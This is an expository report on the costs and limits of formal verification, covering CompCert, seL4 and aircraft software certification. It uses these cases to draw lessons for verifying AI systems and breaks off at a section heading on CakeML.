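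Developers of the most critical aircraft software, though, had often turned optimization off completely, so highly optimized GCC was never the alternative for many of CompCert's intended users. CompCert's code is fast compared with unoptimized code. Leroy and colleagues report that CompCert reduced the calculated worst-case running time of an Airbus flight control program. *Formally verified compilation*, a page by AbsInt, which sells CompCert, quotes a 2018 finding by the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen that processor load was about 28% lower with CompCert than with its conventional compiler. Sellers pick favourable examples, but a verified compiler could save running time in this market.

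### Random testing with Csmith

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) provides the best independent evidence about CompCert's reliability. The researchers built Csmith, which generates random C programs, and compiled each program with several compilers. They then ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

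Comparing compilers' outputs only works if each test program has a single correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour where the compiler may choose between options, and correct compilers could produce different outputs for a program that relied on any of them. Csmith analysed each new piece of code as it generated it, threw away unsafe pieces and added run-time checks. The finished program printed a checksum of its global variables, so any wrong value was likely to change the output.

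Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs were in the middle end, which performs most of the optimizations. The usual cause was a faulty check of whether an optimization was safe to apply.

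CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. Six wrong-code bugs were in the unproved front end, which prepared the source program for the verified passes. In one, CompCert 1.6 produced code that evaluated −1 ≤ (1 && x) as false, although that comparison is always true because the right-hand side is 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's specification of PowerPC assembly, which omitted the size limit on a 16-bit field, so the compiler could generate numbers too large to fit. The assembler, a separate program that turns assembly into machine code, caught these errors.

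Yang and colleagues found no middle-end bugs in CompCert. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years. CompCert had fewer optimizations than GCC, which might explain some of the difference. But simplicity alone does not make a compiler reliable, since they found that TCC, a small compiler with hardly any optimizations, was much buggier than GCC.

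Two later runs of a million random programs each, on CompCert 2.0 and 2.1, also found no wrong code. With optimization turned off, GCC and LLVM's C compiler made only one error between them. CompCert's advantage is therefore mainly that its optimized code is also reliable.

Testing was cheaper than verification. Yang and colleagues estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines, or at most about $325,000 in total. The 2009 version of CompCert cost about $900,000 at the $300,000 per person-year assumed for Intel. But the testers could not tell how many bugs were left in GCC and LLVM.

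### What remains unproved

Leroy's 2009 article listed what a CompCert user still had to trust:

- the definitions of C and PowerPC assembly
- the parser, assembler and linker
- the tools that turn the Rocq code into a runnable compiler
- Rocq itself

Leroy worried most about the definitions and least about Rocq. The developers have since shortened the list. Version 2.3 added a verified parser in 2014, and AbsInt developed Valex, which compares the finished executable with the assembly code CompCert generated. CakeML deals with the third item by compiling itself.

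Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, looked for places where errors could still lead to wrong code. They identified possible problems in the language definitions and in the way CompCert calls unproved helper programs. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) notes that the last two or three phases, depending on the processor, are also unproved. A test suite that included random programs had found code-generation bugs in official releases.

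### Upkeep and funding

CompCert has kept changing since its first public release in 2008. Adapting it to ARM processors took about three weeks and changed less than 15% of the code and proofs. Adding 64-bit integers was much harder, because they created new cases in nearly every part of the compiler. The source listing for version 3.16 shows 20 passes with correctness proofs (CompCert, 2025).

The proofs also need work when the compiler doesn't change. CompCert 1.4.1 did exactly what version 1.4 did and was released only to work with a newer version of Rocq. Many later releases included similar updates. The release history gives no figures for this labour, so there is no good estimate of the cost ratio after 18 years of upkeep.

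Public research money, including a grant from France's national research agency, paid for much of the original work. In 2014 Inria agreed to let the German company AbsInt sell and support CompCert. Researchers can download the source code for free, while companies buy commercial licences from AbsInt.

AbsInt did not have to recover the full cost of the original proof from its customers, but it had to add much of what they needed, including debugging support and a test suite for the unproved parts. Safety-critical users also needed evidence that regulators would accept, and the compiler was first qualified for certified avionics software only in 2026, after what the project called "a huge effort".

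## seL4: the cost of a verified operating system kernel, 2004 to today

Even a correctly compiled program depends on the operating system kernel, which can overwrite any program's memory. In late 2004 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, began a pilot project for seL4, a new kernel they meant to prove correct in Isabelle. Isabelle lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009.

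seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only the services that cannot safely run elsewhere. It protects memory, switches between threads (separate strands of execution) and passes messages between programs. File systems, networking and almost all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants that right. The 2009 version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines.

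### From specification to binary code

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes three versions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one before. One example is the scheduler, which decides which thread runs next. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. The executable specification requires it to search the queues from the highest priority down and let threads of equal priority take turns. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

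The kernel's designers wrote the middle version in Haskell, a functional programming language, and ran real programs on it with a hardware simulator. A tool translated the Haskell into Isabelle. The designers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, because Haskell programs need a run-time system that is much larger than seL4 and would have been hard to verify.

The proof has two steps, which combine into one result:

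behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the executable specification ⊆ behaviours of the abstract specification

Each step of the proof matches the states of two versions of the kernel, much as Leroy did for CompCert's passes. In the model, programs outside the kernel can do anything to the memory they can reach, so the result holds even if those programs are malicious.

The 2009 proof covered only the C code and assumed that the compiler, GCC, compiled it correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports a further step that took about 2 person-years. An automatic tool, helped by SMT solvers, proves that the binary code GCC produced does what the C code does. The team could therefore keep an ordinary optimizing compiler, but had to run the check again on each new binary.

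### Invariants

Most of the labour went into invariants, conditions that must hold before and after every kernel operation. Suppose the kernel keeps its threads in a list where each entry points to the next one and the previous one. One invariant is that if A's next entry is B, then B's previous entry is A. Inserting a new thread between A and B takes several writes to memory, and the invariant is false partway through. The proof has to show that the last write restores it and that nothing relies on it in the meantime. It also has to show that no other kernel operation damages the list.

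The team proved more than 150 invariants. Some would hold in any well-written program, such as the rule that a pointer to a thread must actually point to a thread. The difficult ones were specific to seL4. For example, if a capability to reply to a thread exists anywhere in memory, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it makes one quick pointer check to confirm that nothing still refers to the block. The proof that this check is enough relies on a chain of invariants.

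Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first step of the proof, or about 6.4 of 8 person-years. They may also explain why the work grows so fast with size. A kernel with twice as many operations and twice as many invariants has four times as many combinations to prove. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points out that modular design could help. If work grows with the square of the specification's size n, then k separate modules of equal size need

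k × (n/k)² = n²/k

so ten modules would need a tenth of the work. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, and it helps little with a microkernel, whose functions depend heavily on one another. An AI system's safety specification might be just as hard to divide.

### The accounts in person-years

The 2014 paper gives the fullest breakdown, although Klein and colleagues describe most of these figures as rough, conservative estimates:

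| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and Haskell prototype | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Reusable tools, libraries and models of C | 9 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the specifications and proofs specific to seL4 took 11.5. The often-quoted total of 25 person-years comes from another account by Klein and also includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped.

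Having built the tools, the team expected to verify a similar new kernel in 6 person-years, or 8 including the kernel itself. No single cost ratio follows from all this:

| Work counted | Person-years | Baseline | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including tools | 22.7 | seL4 without proof, 2.2 | 10.3 |
| Everything except tools | 13.7 | seL4 without proof, 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Everything, including tools | 22.7 | Pistachio, 6 | 3.8 |
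| Everything except tools | 13.7 | Pistachio, 6 | 2.3 |
| Projected second kernel | 8 | seL4 without proof, 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Projected second kernel | 8 | Standard estimate, 4 | 2.0 |

Pistachio belongs to the same L4 family, and its developers in Karlsruhe had already written one kernel. In a 2016 post on microkerneldude, Heiser estimated that seL4 cost 2 to 3 times as much as Pistachio. This matches the table only if the tools are left out. The standard estimate comes from SLOCCount, a program that predicts labour from the number of lines of code.

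The baseline of 2.2 person-years is probably too low. Before the proof of the C code began, student use and work on an x86 version had exposed 16 bugs. The proof then uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips, such as a test for 0 to see whether an interrupt was active, when the hardware uses 255 to mean "none". A company would have had to find many of these bugs before selling the kernel, and the 2.2 person-years don't include that work. But Pistachio is a different kernel, and the effort it took may reflect its own design more than the effort seL4 would have needed without a proof. Klein and colleagues argue that prototyping in Haskell saved so much work that it makes sense even for teams with no interest in proof.

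Whether to include tools matters more for a forecast. A team verifying a second kernel can reuse most of the 9 person-years of groundwork. The first team to prove something about a new kind of AI system probably can't, so it should expect a ratio closer to 10 than to 2 at 2009 productivity.

seL4 took 1.6 person-years per thousand lines without tools and 2.6 with them, roughly four to six times CompCert's figure. The specifications account for only 2% of the total. If AI had done all the proof work and tool-building for nothing, the ratio would have been (2.2 + 0.5) / 2.2, or about 1.2. This flatters the specifications a little, because the Haskell prototype did much of their work and counts as building. The first proof step also led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, and around half of those fixed mistakes in the algorithms or design. Even with free proofs, somebody would have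 had to decide what the kernel should do in each of those cases.

### Dollars per line

The 2014 paper gives a cost of $362 per line of code for the whole 22.7 person-years, and a projected $127 per line for a second kernel. Heiser's post gives "less than $400", which he says excludes one-off spending on tools, although the paper's figure includes that spending. Klein's other account gives $700 per line for all 25 person-years.

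Different labour rates explain most of the disagreement. For 8,700 lines, $362 a line comes to about $3.1 million, or $139,000 per person-year. Klein's $700 a line works out at $244,000 per person-year. The 22.7 person-years would cost about $640 a line at Klein's rate, and about $780 a line at the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier for Intel and CompCert.

seL4 is usually compared with INTEGRITY, a high-assurance kernel sold by the American company Green Hills. Heiser cites the company's own estimate, from around 2006, of about $1,000 a line for design, implementation, validation, evaluation and certification. seL4 is 22% to 64% cheaper, depending on which of these labour rates is used, but its costs don't include certification. INTEGRITY's proof was also weaker. It covered only the separation of data between programs, and it applied to a handwritten model of the kernel that engineers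 linked to the code by careful informal argument.

The 2009 paper gave the going rate for certification as $10,000 a line, which Klein and colleagues later called an embarrassing typo for $1,000. Some readers may meet comparisons based on the wrong figure, which would have put the cost of certifying seL4 at $87 million.

### Why the security proofs cost less

Functional correctness guarantees that the kernel follows its specification, but the specification could still allow one program to spy on another. The team therefore also proved two security properties, integrity (a program cannot change data without permission) and confidentiality (a program cannot learn data without permission).

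The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving integrity directly for the C code would have taken about ten times as long, or around 6 person-years. The team saved this effort by using the earlier proof that every behaviour of the C code is also a behaviour of the abstract specification. If nothing the specification allows can violate integrity, the C code can't violate it either, so the team only had to reason about the specification, which is about a third as long as the code and much simpler.

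Confidentiality doesn't carry over as easily. If a specification allows an operation to return either 0 or 1, an implementation that returns one bit of somebody's password meets the specification but leaks the bit. To rule this out, the team had to remove such choices from the specification wherever a program could see the result, and then repair the existing proofs.

| Confidentiality work | Person-months |
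|---|---|
| Changing the scheduler to close a leak | 1.8 |
| Removing choices from the specification and repairing proofs | 18.5 |
| Proving confidentiality | 20.4 |
| Total | 40.7 |

Nearly half of the effort went into reworking a specification that had already been proved correct for another purpose. Klein and colleagues still consider the total effort "massively smaller" than a direct proof on the C code would have needed. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues describe the result as the first complete machine-checked proof of its kind for a general-purpose microkernel.

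The team also wrote a specification that describes the kernel in terms of who holds which capabilities, and proved that it matches the abstract one. That work took 2 person-years. Together with the security proofs (4.1), the binary check (2) and a proved shortcut for messages (0.4), it brought the total to 31.2 person-years by 2014. This is about 14 times the original 2.2, but it covers far more than the functional correctness of some C code.

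### Speed and missing features

Earlier verified kernels were painfully slow. A project at UCLA in the 1970s simplified its kernel so much for the sake of the proofs that it ran ten times slower, and the team finished only a fifth of the implementation proofs. seL4 did much better. Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so developers judge it mainly by how many processor cycles a message takes:

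| Kernel, on the same Arm processor | Cycles per one-way message |
|---|---|
| OKL4 2.1, unverified, hand-written assembly | 206 |
| OKL4 2.1, unverified, ordinary C | 756 |
| seL4 in 2009, shortcut not yet verified | 224 |
| seL4 after the proof exposed errors in the shortcut | 259 |
| seL4 in 2014, verified | 227 |
| seL4 in 2014, best unverified version | 188 |

The verified version of seL4 was 10% slower than OKL4's assembly and 21% slower than seL4's best unverified version. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but they doubted that small gains on particular processors would always be worth the proof work.

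Verification slowed the worst case more. seL4 mostly ignores interrupts while it works and checks for them only at a few chosen points, because each additional point would have added new invariants, most of them hard to prove. In 2014 the team calculated that an interrupt might have to wait up to 481 microseconds. They estimated that dropping the verification requirement could reduce this to about 60, compared with 41 for QNX, a commercial real-time system.

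Users also have to supply nearly everything that a microkernel omits. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" and says that most successful deployments so far involved its creators or companies that hired several graduates from the creators' university. seL4 now runs in national security systems and in electric cars from the Chinese maker NIO. Ready-made operating systems built on it have begun to make adoption easier. Heiser concedes that the effort of the original proof made sense only because so many products can reuse the kernel.

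### What changes cost

The cost of repairing seL4's proofs depends less on how much code changes than on how many invariants the change disturbs:

| Change | Time to build | Proof work |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines several existing ones | 1 day | under a week |
| A shortcut for common messages | – | 5 person-months |
| A new scheduling method | – | 9 person-months |
| Single-use reply capabilities | – | about 1 person-year |
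| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

Adding reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel normally creates and deletes capabilities under strict conditions, but now it had to do so while passing a message, when some of the facts the old proofs relied on were false. This change and the one in the last row came before the proof was finished in 2009, so the 20 person-years probably include them.

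A verified kernel needs less bug-fixing, but a developer who redesigns a system every few months would mostly be making the kinds of change that take a lot of work. The seL4 figures come from a kernel whose purpose and basic design stayed the same for years.

By 2014 the proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines, and Heiser now puts the proofs at well over a million, for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Most of this growth presumably came from proving more properties and covering more processors.

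Even a result about an unchanged kernel can go out of date. The analysis of seL4's worst-case timing lapsed because Arm stopped publishing how long its processors' instructions take. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) describes how researchers recently revived it for open-source RISC-V processors.

### New processors, real-time use and multiple cores

The original proof was for one family of 32-bit Arm chips. Porting it to the 64-bit Arm chips now in wide use took years. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the 64-bit proofs of functional correctness in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026 (Proofcraft 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. Proofcraft gives no labour figures, so we can't say how much work a port takes relative to the first proof.

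The real-time version took longer still. It lets a designer limit how much processor time each task may use, so that a network driver, for example, cannot take the time a car's brake software needs. Researchers published the design in 2018, but the proof of functional correctness did not come until June 2026, and it covers only RISC-V. The proof for 64-bit Arm is under way.

Lack of money was part of the reason for the eight-year delay in verifying seL4's real-time features. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* describes how a gift from one member paid for the framework for proofs about some 500 C functions, and asks for more funding to finish them. Eight years is a long delay for a feature that the foundation considers indispensable for cars, and many users probably didn't wait. The proofs were still useful when they came. The foundation's *seL4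 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) credits them with exposing a number of the bugs fixed in that version.

seL4's proofs also still apply only to a single processor core. With several cores, two operations can interleave in a huge number of ways, and an invariant that one core has briefly broken may be visible to another. Proofcraft and others avoid much of this with a multikernel design, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Its verification is in progress with German government funding.

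### What remains unproved in 2026

The proofs still take several things on trust:

- the code that starts the kernel
- a small amount of assembly code
- the handling of caches and address translation
- the processor itself

This list turned out to matter in July 2026, when version 16.0.0 fixed a critical bug on some 32-bit Arm systems. A program could crash the whole system by requesting a cache clean for a page of memory that was no longer in use, because the kernel didn't check for this. Every earlier version had the bug, including the verified ones, whose proof assumed that cache operations were safe. The theorem was still true, since the 2009 paper ruled out crashes only "as long as our assumptions hold". A second bug in verified versions let one thread disturb a register belonging to another. It was in the code for switching between threads, which the proof also assumed to be correct.

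Other recent security bugs were also outside the proofs. The fixes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) concerned unverified configurations or parts of the kernel, and a crash fixed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) affected only unverified x86 systems. Version 17.0.0 followed an audit of the unproved code, and the foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems. As with CompCert, the proofs seem to have worked very well where they apply, but they also make it clear that attackers should look for bugs in the unverified code.

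Timing is a harder gap to close. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) gives the basic example. Two programs share a cache, the small fast memory near the processor. The first fills part of it with its own data, waits for the second to run, and then times how long its data takes to read. A slow read means the second program has used that part of the cache. By repeating this, the first program can get information about the second without reading its memory. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't rule out this leak because the proof's model has no clock.

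A defence called time protection gives each program its own share of the larger caches. When the kernel switches programs, it clears the smaller caches and waits until a fixed time has passed. Researchers had this working on Arm and x86 by 2019, but the proof was still unfinished in July 2026, even for the abstract specification. The proof attempt had also broken many of seL4's existing proofs. A change of approach, which Sison calls crucial, removed the main cause.

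Sison also argues that seL4 "has not been proved functionally correct enough to verify its users". The existing theorem relates the kernel's code to a specification of the kernel. Verifying a program that runs on seL4 requires a different kind of statement, such as what the program's memory will contain after it calls the kernel to receive a message. For now, researchers verifying LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, have to assume such statements about the kernel. Heiser expects them to finish the LionsOS proofs in 2027.

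## Aircraft software certification, 1992 to 2026

An airliner runs millions of lines of code, hundreds of times as many as seL4 contains, and most of that code has no proof. Aircraft makers rely instead on certification under DO-178B, a standard published in 1992, and its 2011 replacement, DO-178C. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that no deaths since 1992 have been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements, and that the errors found in working systems tend to be in the requirements. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit that pattern. The design allowed the flight control software to rely on one sensor, and false readings from that sensor made the software repeatedly push the nose down.

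### Levels, objectives and evidence

A safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level according to what its failure could cause, from A (catastrophe) to E (no effect on safety). DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. It does not require a particular programming language or development method. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the manufacturer or supplier produces the evidence, accredited evaluators check it, and the aviation authorities oversee the evaluators.

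Developers work down from the requirements for the whole system to high-level software requirements, low-level requirements, source code and executable code. A high-level requirement might be that the program never enters a certain error state. A low-level one might specify what a single function must calculate from its inputs. Traceability means that developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. Testers check each requirement with normal and abnormal inputs. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking.

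### A worked case of test coverage

Level A tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For each condition in a decision, two tests have to show that changing that condition alone changes the outcome. Suppose an aircraft's spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after touchdown, should extend under this rule:

weight on wheels and (wheels spinning or thrust reversers open)

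Four tests are enough:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Reversers open | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 3 and 4 only in the reversers. The three conditions have eight combinations, so these four tests leave half of them untested. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, and 11 tests could be enough.

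If the programmer had written "one or the other but not both" instead of "or", the faulty code would still pass all four tests with full coverage. It would fail when the aircraft has weight on its wheels, the wheels are spinning and the reversers are open, which could happen on any ordinary landing. Testers would almost certainly try an ordinary landing, because they derive their tests from the requirements and use coverage only to look for gaps. But coverage would be 100% with or without that test.

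Certification doesn't establish that software is correct for all inputs. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels et al., 2009) calls it process-based assurance. Authorities trust the software because its developers carried out the required activities, and the standard emphasises those activities because reviews and tests can't prove that no errors remain. DO-178C doesn't state why its objectives should make software safe enough, so NASA researchers had to reconstruct that argument in a study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

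The main alternative to following a standard is a safety case, an explicit argument that one particular system is safe. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, thought that safety cases could give stronger assurance at lower cost, because developers could leave out work that didn't matter for their system. But a one-off argument may have had very little of the scrutiny that many people have given a standard. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, found that its safety case was worthless.

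### What certification costs

Cost figures for certified software are patchy. Some of the most useful come from a 2009 estimate for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which gave the number of finished lines one person produces per day. The last column below converts this to person-years, assuming 220 working days a year:

| Level | Effect of a failure | Lines per person per day | Person-years per thousand lines |
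|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 3–12 | 0.4–1.5 |
| B | hazardous | 8–20 | 0.2–0.6 |
| C | major | 15–40 | 0.1–0.3 |
| D | minor | 25–64 | 0.07–0.2 |

Level A software takes five to eight times as much labour as level D. Good teams can write about 16 lines a day of embedded software that is important but that no one's life depends on, so level A takes up to five times as much work as good ordinary engineering. Klein and colleagues gave about the same multiple for seL4. Excluding work on its tools, seL4 took 1.6 person-years per thousand lines, slightly more than the most labour-intensive level A software, and this work produced a proof but no certificate.

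Most of the money goes on verification, in the broad sense of all checking. Moy and Ledinot cite an estimate that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on everything else. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) reports that verification made up about 70% of development costs at Airbus. The whole project therefore cost about 3.3 times as much as the work other than verification, a little less than the factor of four estimated earlier for chips.

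Figures from companies that sell certification tools or services vary more widely. Synopsys, which sold code-checking tools and so had a reason to make certification look expensive, put it at $25 to $100 a line and said the most critical code could cost twice as much. The consultant Hilderman (2014) wrote in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* that DO-178B had raised costs by only 20–40%, and that DO-178C could add more. Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, from Hilderman's company, Afuzion, compares certified software with good financial or consumer software, whose developers already do plenty of testing. Afuzion also has a reason to make certification look affordable, because it guides clients through the process.

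Afuzion also claims that level B costs little more than level C. Tests of the detailed requirements, which both levels need, already exercise 80–90% of the branches in the code, so level B's stricter coverage rule adds few new tests. If that is right, the expensive step is having to write and test detailed requirements at all.

### Growth in code per aircraft

By rough counts, an Airbus A310 carried 400,000 lines of code, an A320 carried 800,000 and an A330 or A340 carried 2 million. Boeing's 777 had 2.5 million lines of newly written code, or more than 4 million with optional and bought-in software. The Software Engineering Institute (2009), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, found that the amount of code on board had doubled every four years since the mid-1990s. It warned that the industry was reaching the limit of what it could afford. Aerospace companies estimated that 27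 million lines would cost over $10 billion, or about $370 a line. At the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier, that is within the table's range for level A.

The overhead doesn't seem to have fallen during this growth. Cost per line is poorly documented over time, but Brahmi and colleagues say verification took a steadily growing share of Airbus's costs. Most aircraft software still had informal specifications and handwritten tests in 2018, an approach that Brahmi and colleagues say no longer scaled at a reasonable cost. Chip makers, by contrast, kept verification's share of project time roughly level while their designs grew.

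### How DO-333 lets proofs replace tests

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, allows formal methods to be "the primary source of evidence" for many objectives. A proof would catch the faulty spoiler code at once. Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, which doesn't run the program. Moy and Ledinot explain what developers must do instead:

- justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send
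- show that the requirements give an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output
- show that no output depends on an input it shouldn't depend on
- look for code that no requirement calls for

Human reviewers must handle the last of these, because DO-333 doesn't accept formal analysis for it. Formal methods also can't find every missing requirement. A proof that the spoilers follow the rule above wouldn't show that the designers forgot about landing on a flooded runway, where the wheels may not spin.

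Tests on the real hardware are also still required. Souyris and colleagues point out that these tests also uncover faults in the hardware, which for flight controls is often almost as new as the software. A manufacturer that dropped too many software tests would have to find those faults some other way.

### Savings at Airbus and Dassault

Airbus began replacing some unit tests with proofs in 2002, when it still had to persuade the authorities to accept an alternative to DO-178B's methods. It used these "unit proofs" for parts of the critical software on the A380, A400M and A350. An engineer writes the low-level requirements of each C function as a logical contract, a programmer writes the function, and a prover checks that it meets the contract. Souyris and colleagues gave no figure for savings, but Moy and Ledinot say unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because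 it made maintenance easier.

seL4's proofs, by contrast, were a heavy burden to maintain. Airbus probably had an easier time because it proved much less. Each of its unit proofs covers a single function and doesn't depend on the code inside the functions it calls, so a change usually affects only a few proofs. Airbus left the interactions between functions to integration tests, whereas seL4's invariants had to hold across the entire kernel.

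Dassault Aviation measured how much work formal analysis saved on units of about 50,000 lines of flight control software for its Falcon business jets. For every release, engineers had spent about a person-month arguing by hand that no input could violate any of a few hundred internal conditions. Formal analysis also took a person-month to set up, but after that the engineers could mostly rerun it automatically. Dassault saved no work on a first release and about a person-month on each later one. Over ten releases, that would reduce ten person-months to little more than one, unless a major change to the algorithms required more expert work.

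Airbus then redesigned its whole process around formal requirements, aiming to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues had no firm measurements but were "very confident" of achieving a 50% cut. Even if these phases made up half the cost of a project, halving that share would save only a quarter of the total.

The technical results were better than expected. Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2019), in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*, reported on two years of use by about 60 developers, each with 12 days of training:

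| Functions written in C | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,315 | 100% |
| Proved instead of unit-tested | about 3,265 | 98.5% |
| Needed a handwritten loop invariant | 336 | 10% |
| Needed a person to finish part of the proof | 75 | 2.3% |

A loop invariant is a condition that holds on every pass through a loop. Airbus required the new process for all new avionics software developed in-house.

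These proofs were cheap partly because DO-178 already required detailed specifications for every function, so Airbus only had to write them in logic instead of informal pseudo-code. Airbus also had a large budget for unit tests that the proofs could replace, as Intel had with its chips.

### How CompCert earned certification credit

Unit proofs are about source code, but aircraft run the compiler's output. A developer has to either check that output or qualify the compiler, which means showing that it is dependable enough to trust without checking. Qualifying a compiler was so much work that hardly anyone attempted it.

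Airbus therefore checked the compiler's output, using a method that Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues describe in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*. A code generator assembled flight control programs from a small library of operations, such as additions and filters. With optimization turned off, the compiler turned each operation into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Airbus tested every pattern, then automatically confirmed that a new program contained only those patterns. This let Airbus code and verify a million-line program in a few days, but the programs were slow. Adding two numbers took four instructions: two to load the numbers, one to add them and one to store the result. An optimizing compiler can often keep the numbers in registers and use only the add instruction.

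In the 2011 evaluation, CompCert reduced the calculated worst-case running time by 12% compared with Airbus's usual compiler without optimization. The usual compiler achieved an 18.4% reduction with full optimization, but Airbus couldn't see how it worked, so it had no practical way to qualify it. Even with CompCert's proof, Bedin França and colleagues expected qualification to be "very arduous".

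In a 2014 talk, *How much is a mechanized proof worth, certification-wise?*, Leroy summed up what he had learned from the aircraft industry: "A formal verification is not a certification." A compiler used for level A software must meet the strictest of five qualification levels, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software. A prover that only checks code must meet the second-lightest. Leroy described qualifying a C compiler as hypothetical and possibly uneconomic.

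CompCert's proof removed the need to examine the compiler's optimizations and intermediate languages, but the definition of C and the unproved parts still needed evidence. Leroy called the conversion of Rocq code into a runnable program "highly suspect" from a certifier's point of view. Some of the standard's assumptions also fitted formal proof badly. Certifiers prefer separate teams for development and verification, while mathematicians like to prove things about a definition as soon as they have written it. Traceability rules out unexplained extra code, but a correctness proof can't show that the compiler added no dead code. Leroy also judged that random testing with Csmith had no value for certification, although it had produced impressive evidence for CompCert.

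By 2018 Airbus was moving CompCert into operational projects, and Brahmi and colleagues listed the Multi-Function Computer of ATR's regional aircraft among the next projects to use the new process. AbsInt developed CompCert's qualification with guidance from Airbus, and it succeeded in early 2026 for the new generation of that computer on the ATR 42 and 72. The CompCert project announced the qualification in March.

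AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) describes this qualification as the first time that developers could claim certification credit under DO-178C for using a compiler. The credit is for showing that properties of the source code hold in the executable code, even after optimization. A proof about the source code can then replace some of the tests of the executable code against its low-level requirements. AbsInt doesn't say how many tests this saved or how much labour the qualification took.

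The qualification came 18 years after CompCert's first public release and 15 years after the Airbus evaluation. Some of the delay was unrelated to the proof, since DO-333 didn't exist until late 2011 and new aircraft computers are rare. The original proof took only about three person-years, so most of the wait would have remained even if AI had written it in a week. Developers of a guaranteed-safe AI system could face a similar delay wherever they need a regulator's approval.

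Later projects should find qualification easier, because AbsInt now sells a kit of supporting evidence. But *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of another verification tool, warns that a tool may need to be qualified again after each release that changes its capabilities. Aircraft developers therefore have a strong reason to keep using an old version, even when a better one is available. The survey adds that turning proof results into certification evidence still takes considerable expert effort.

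### Rules for machine learning

DO-178C fits neural networks badly, because a network could meet its rules on MC/DC and traceability and still mistake a taxiway for a runway. The code of a simple network is a short loop that multiplies inputs by learned numbers, adds up the results and replaces negative sums with zero. The main decision is whether a sum is negative, so a couple of tests can achieve full MC/DC. Traceability doesn't help either, because the network's behaviour depends on the learned numbers, and no low-level requirement explains why each has the value it does.

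Regulators have therefore been working on separate rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval, in systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers have to provide evidence about the training data, the system's operating conditions and how well the model performs on new inputs. EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA also distinguishes models that have finished learning from those that learn in use, and favours starting with low-risk applications. A retrained model would presumably need new evidence. That requirement is much more practical for an aircraft computer that stays in service for decades than for a frontier system that its developer replaces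 every few months.

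## CakeML: a verified compiler that compiles itself, 2012 to today

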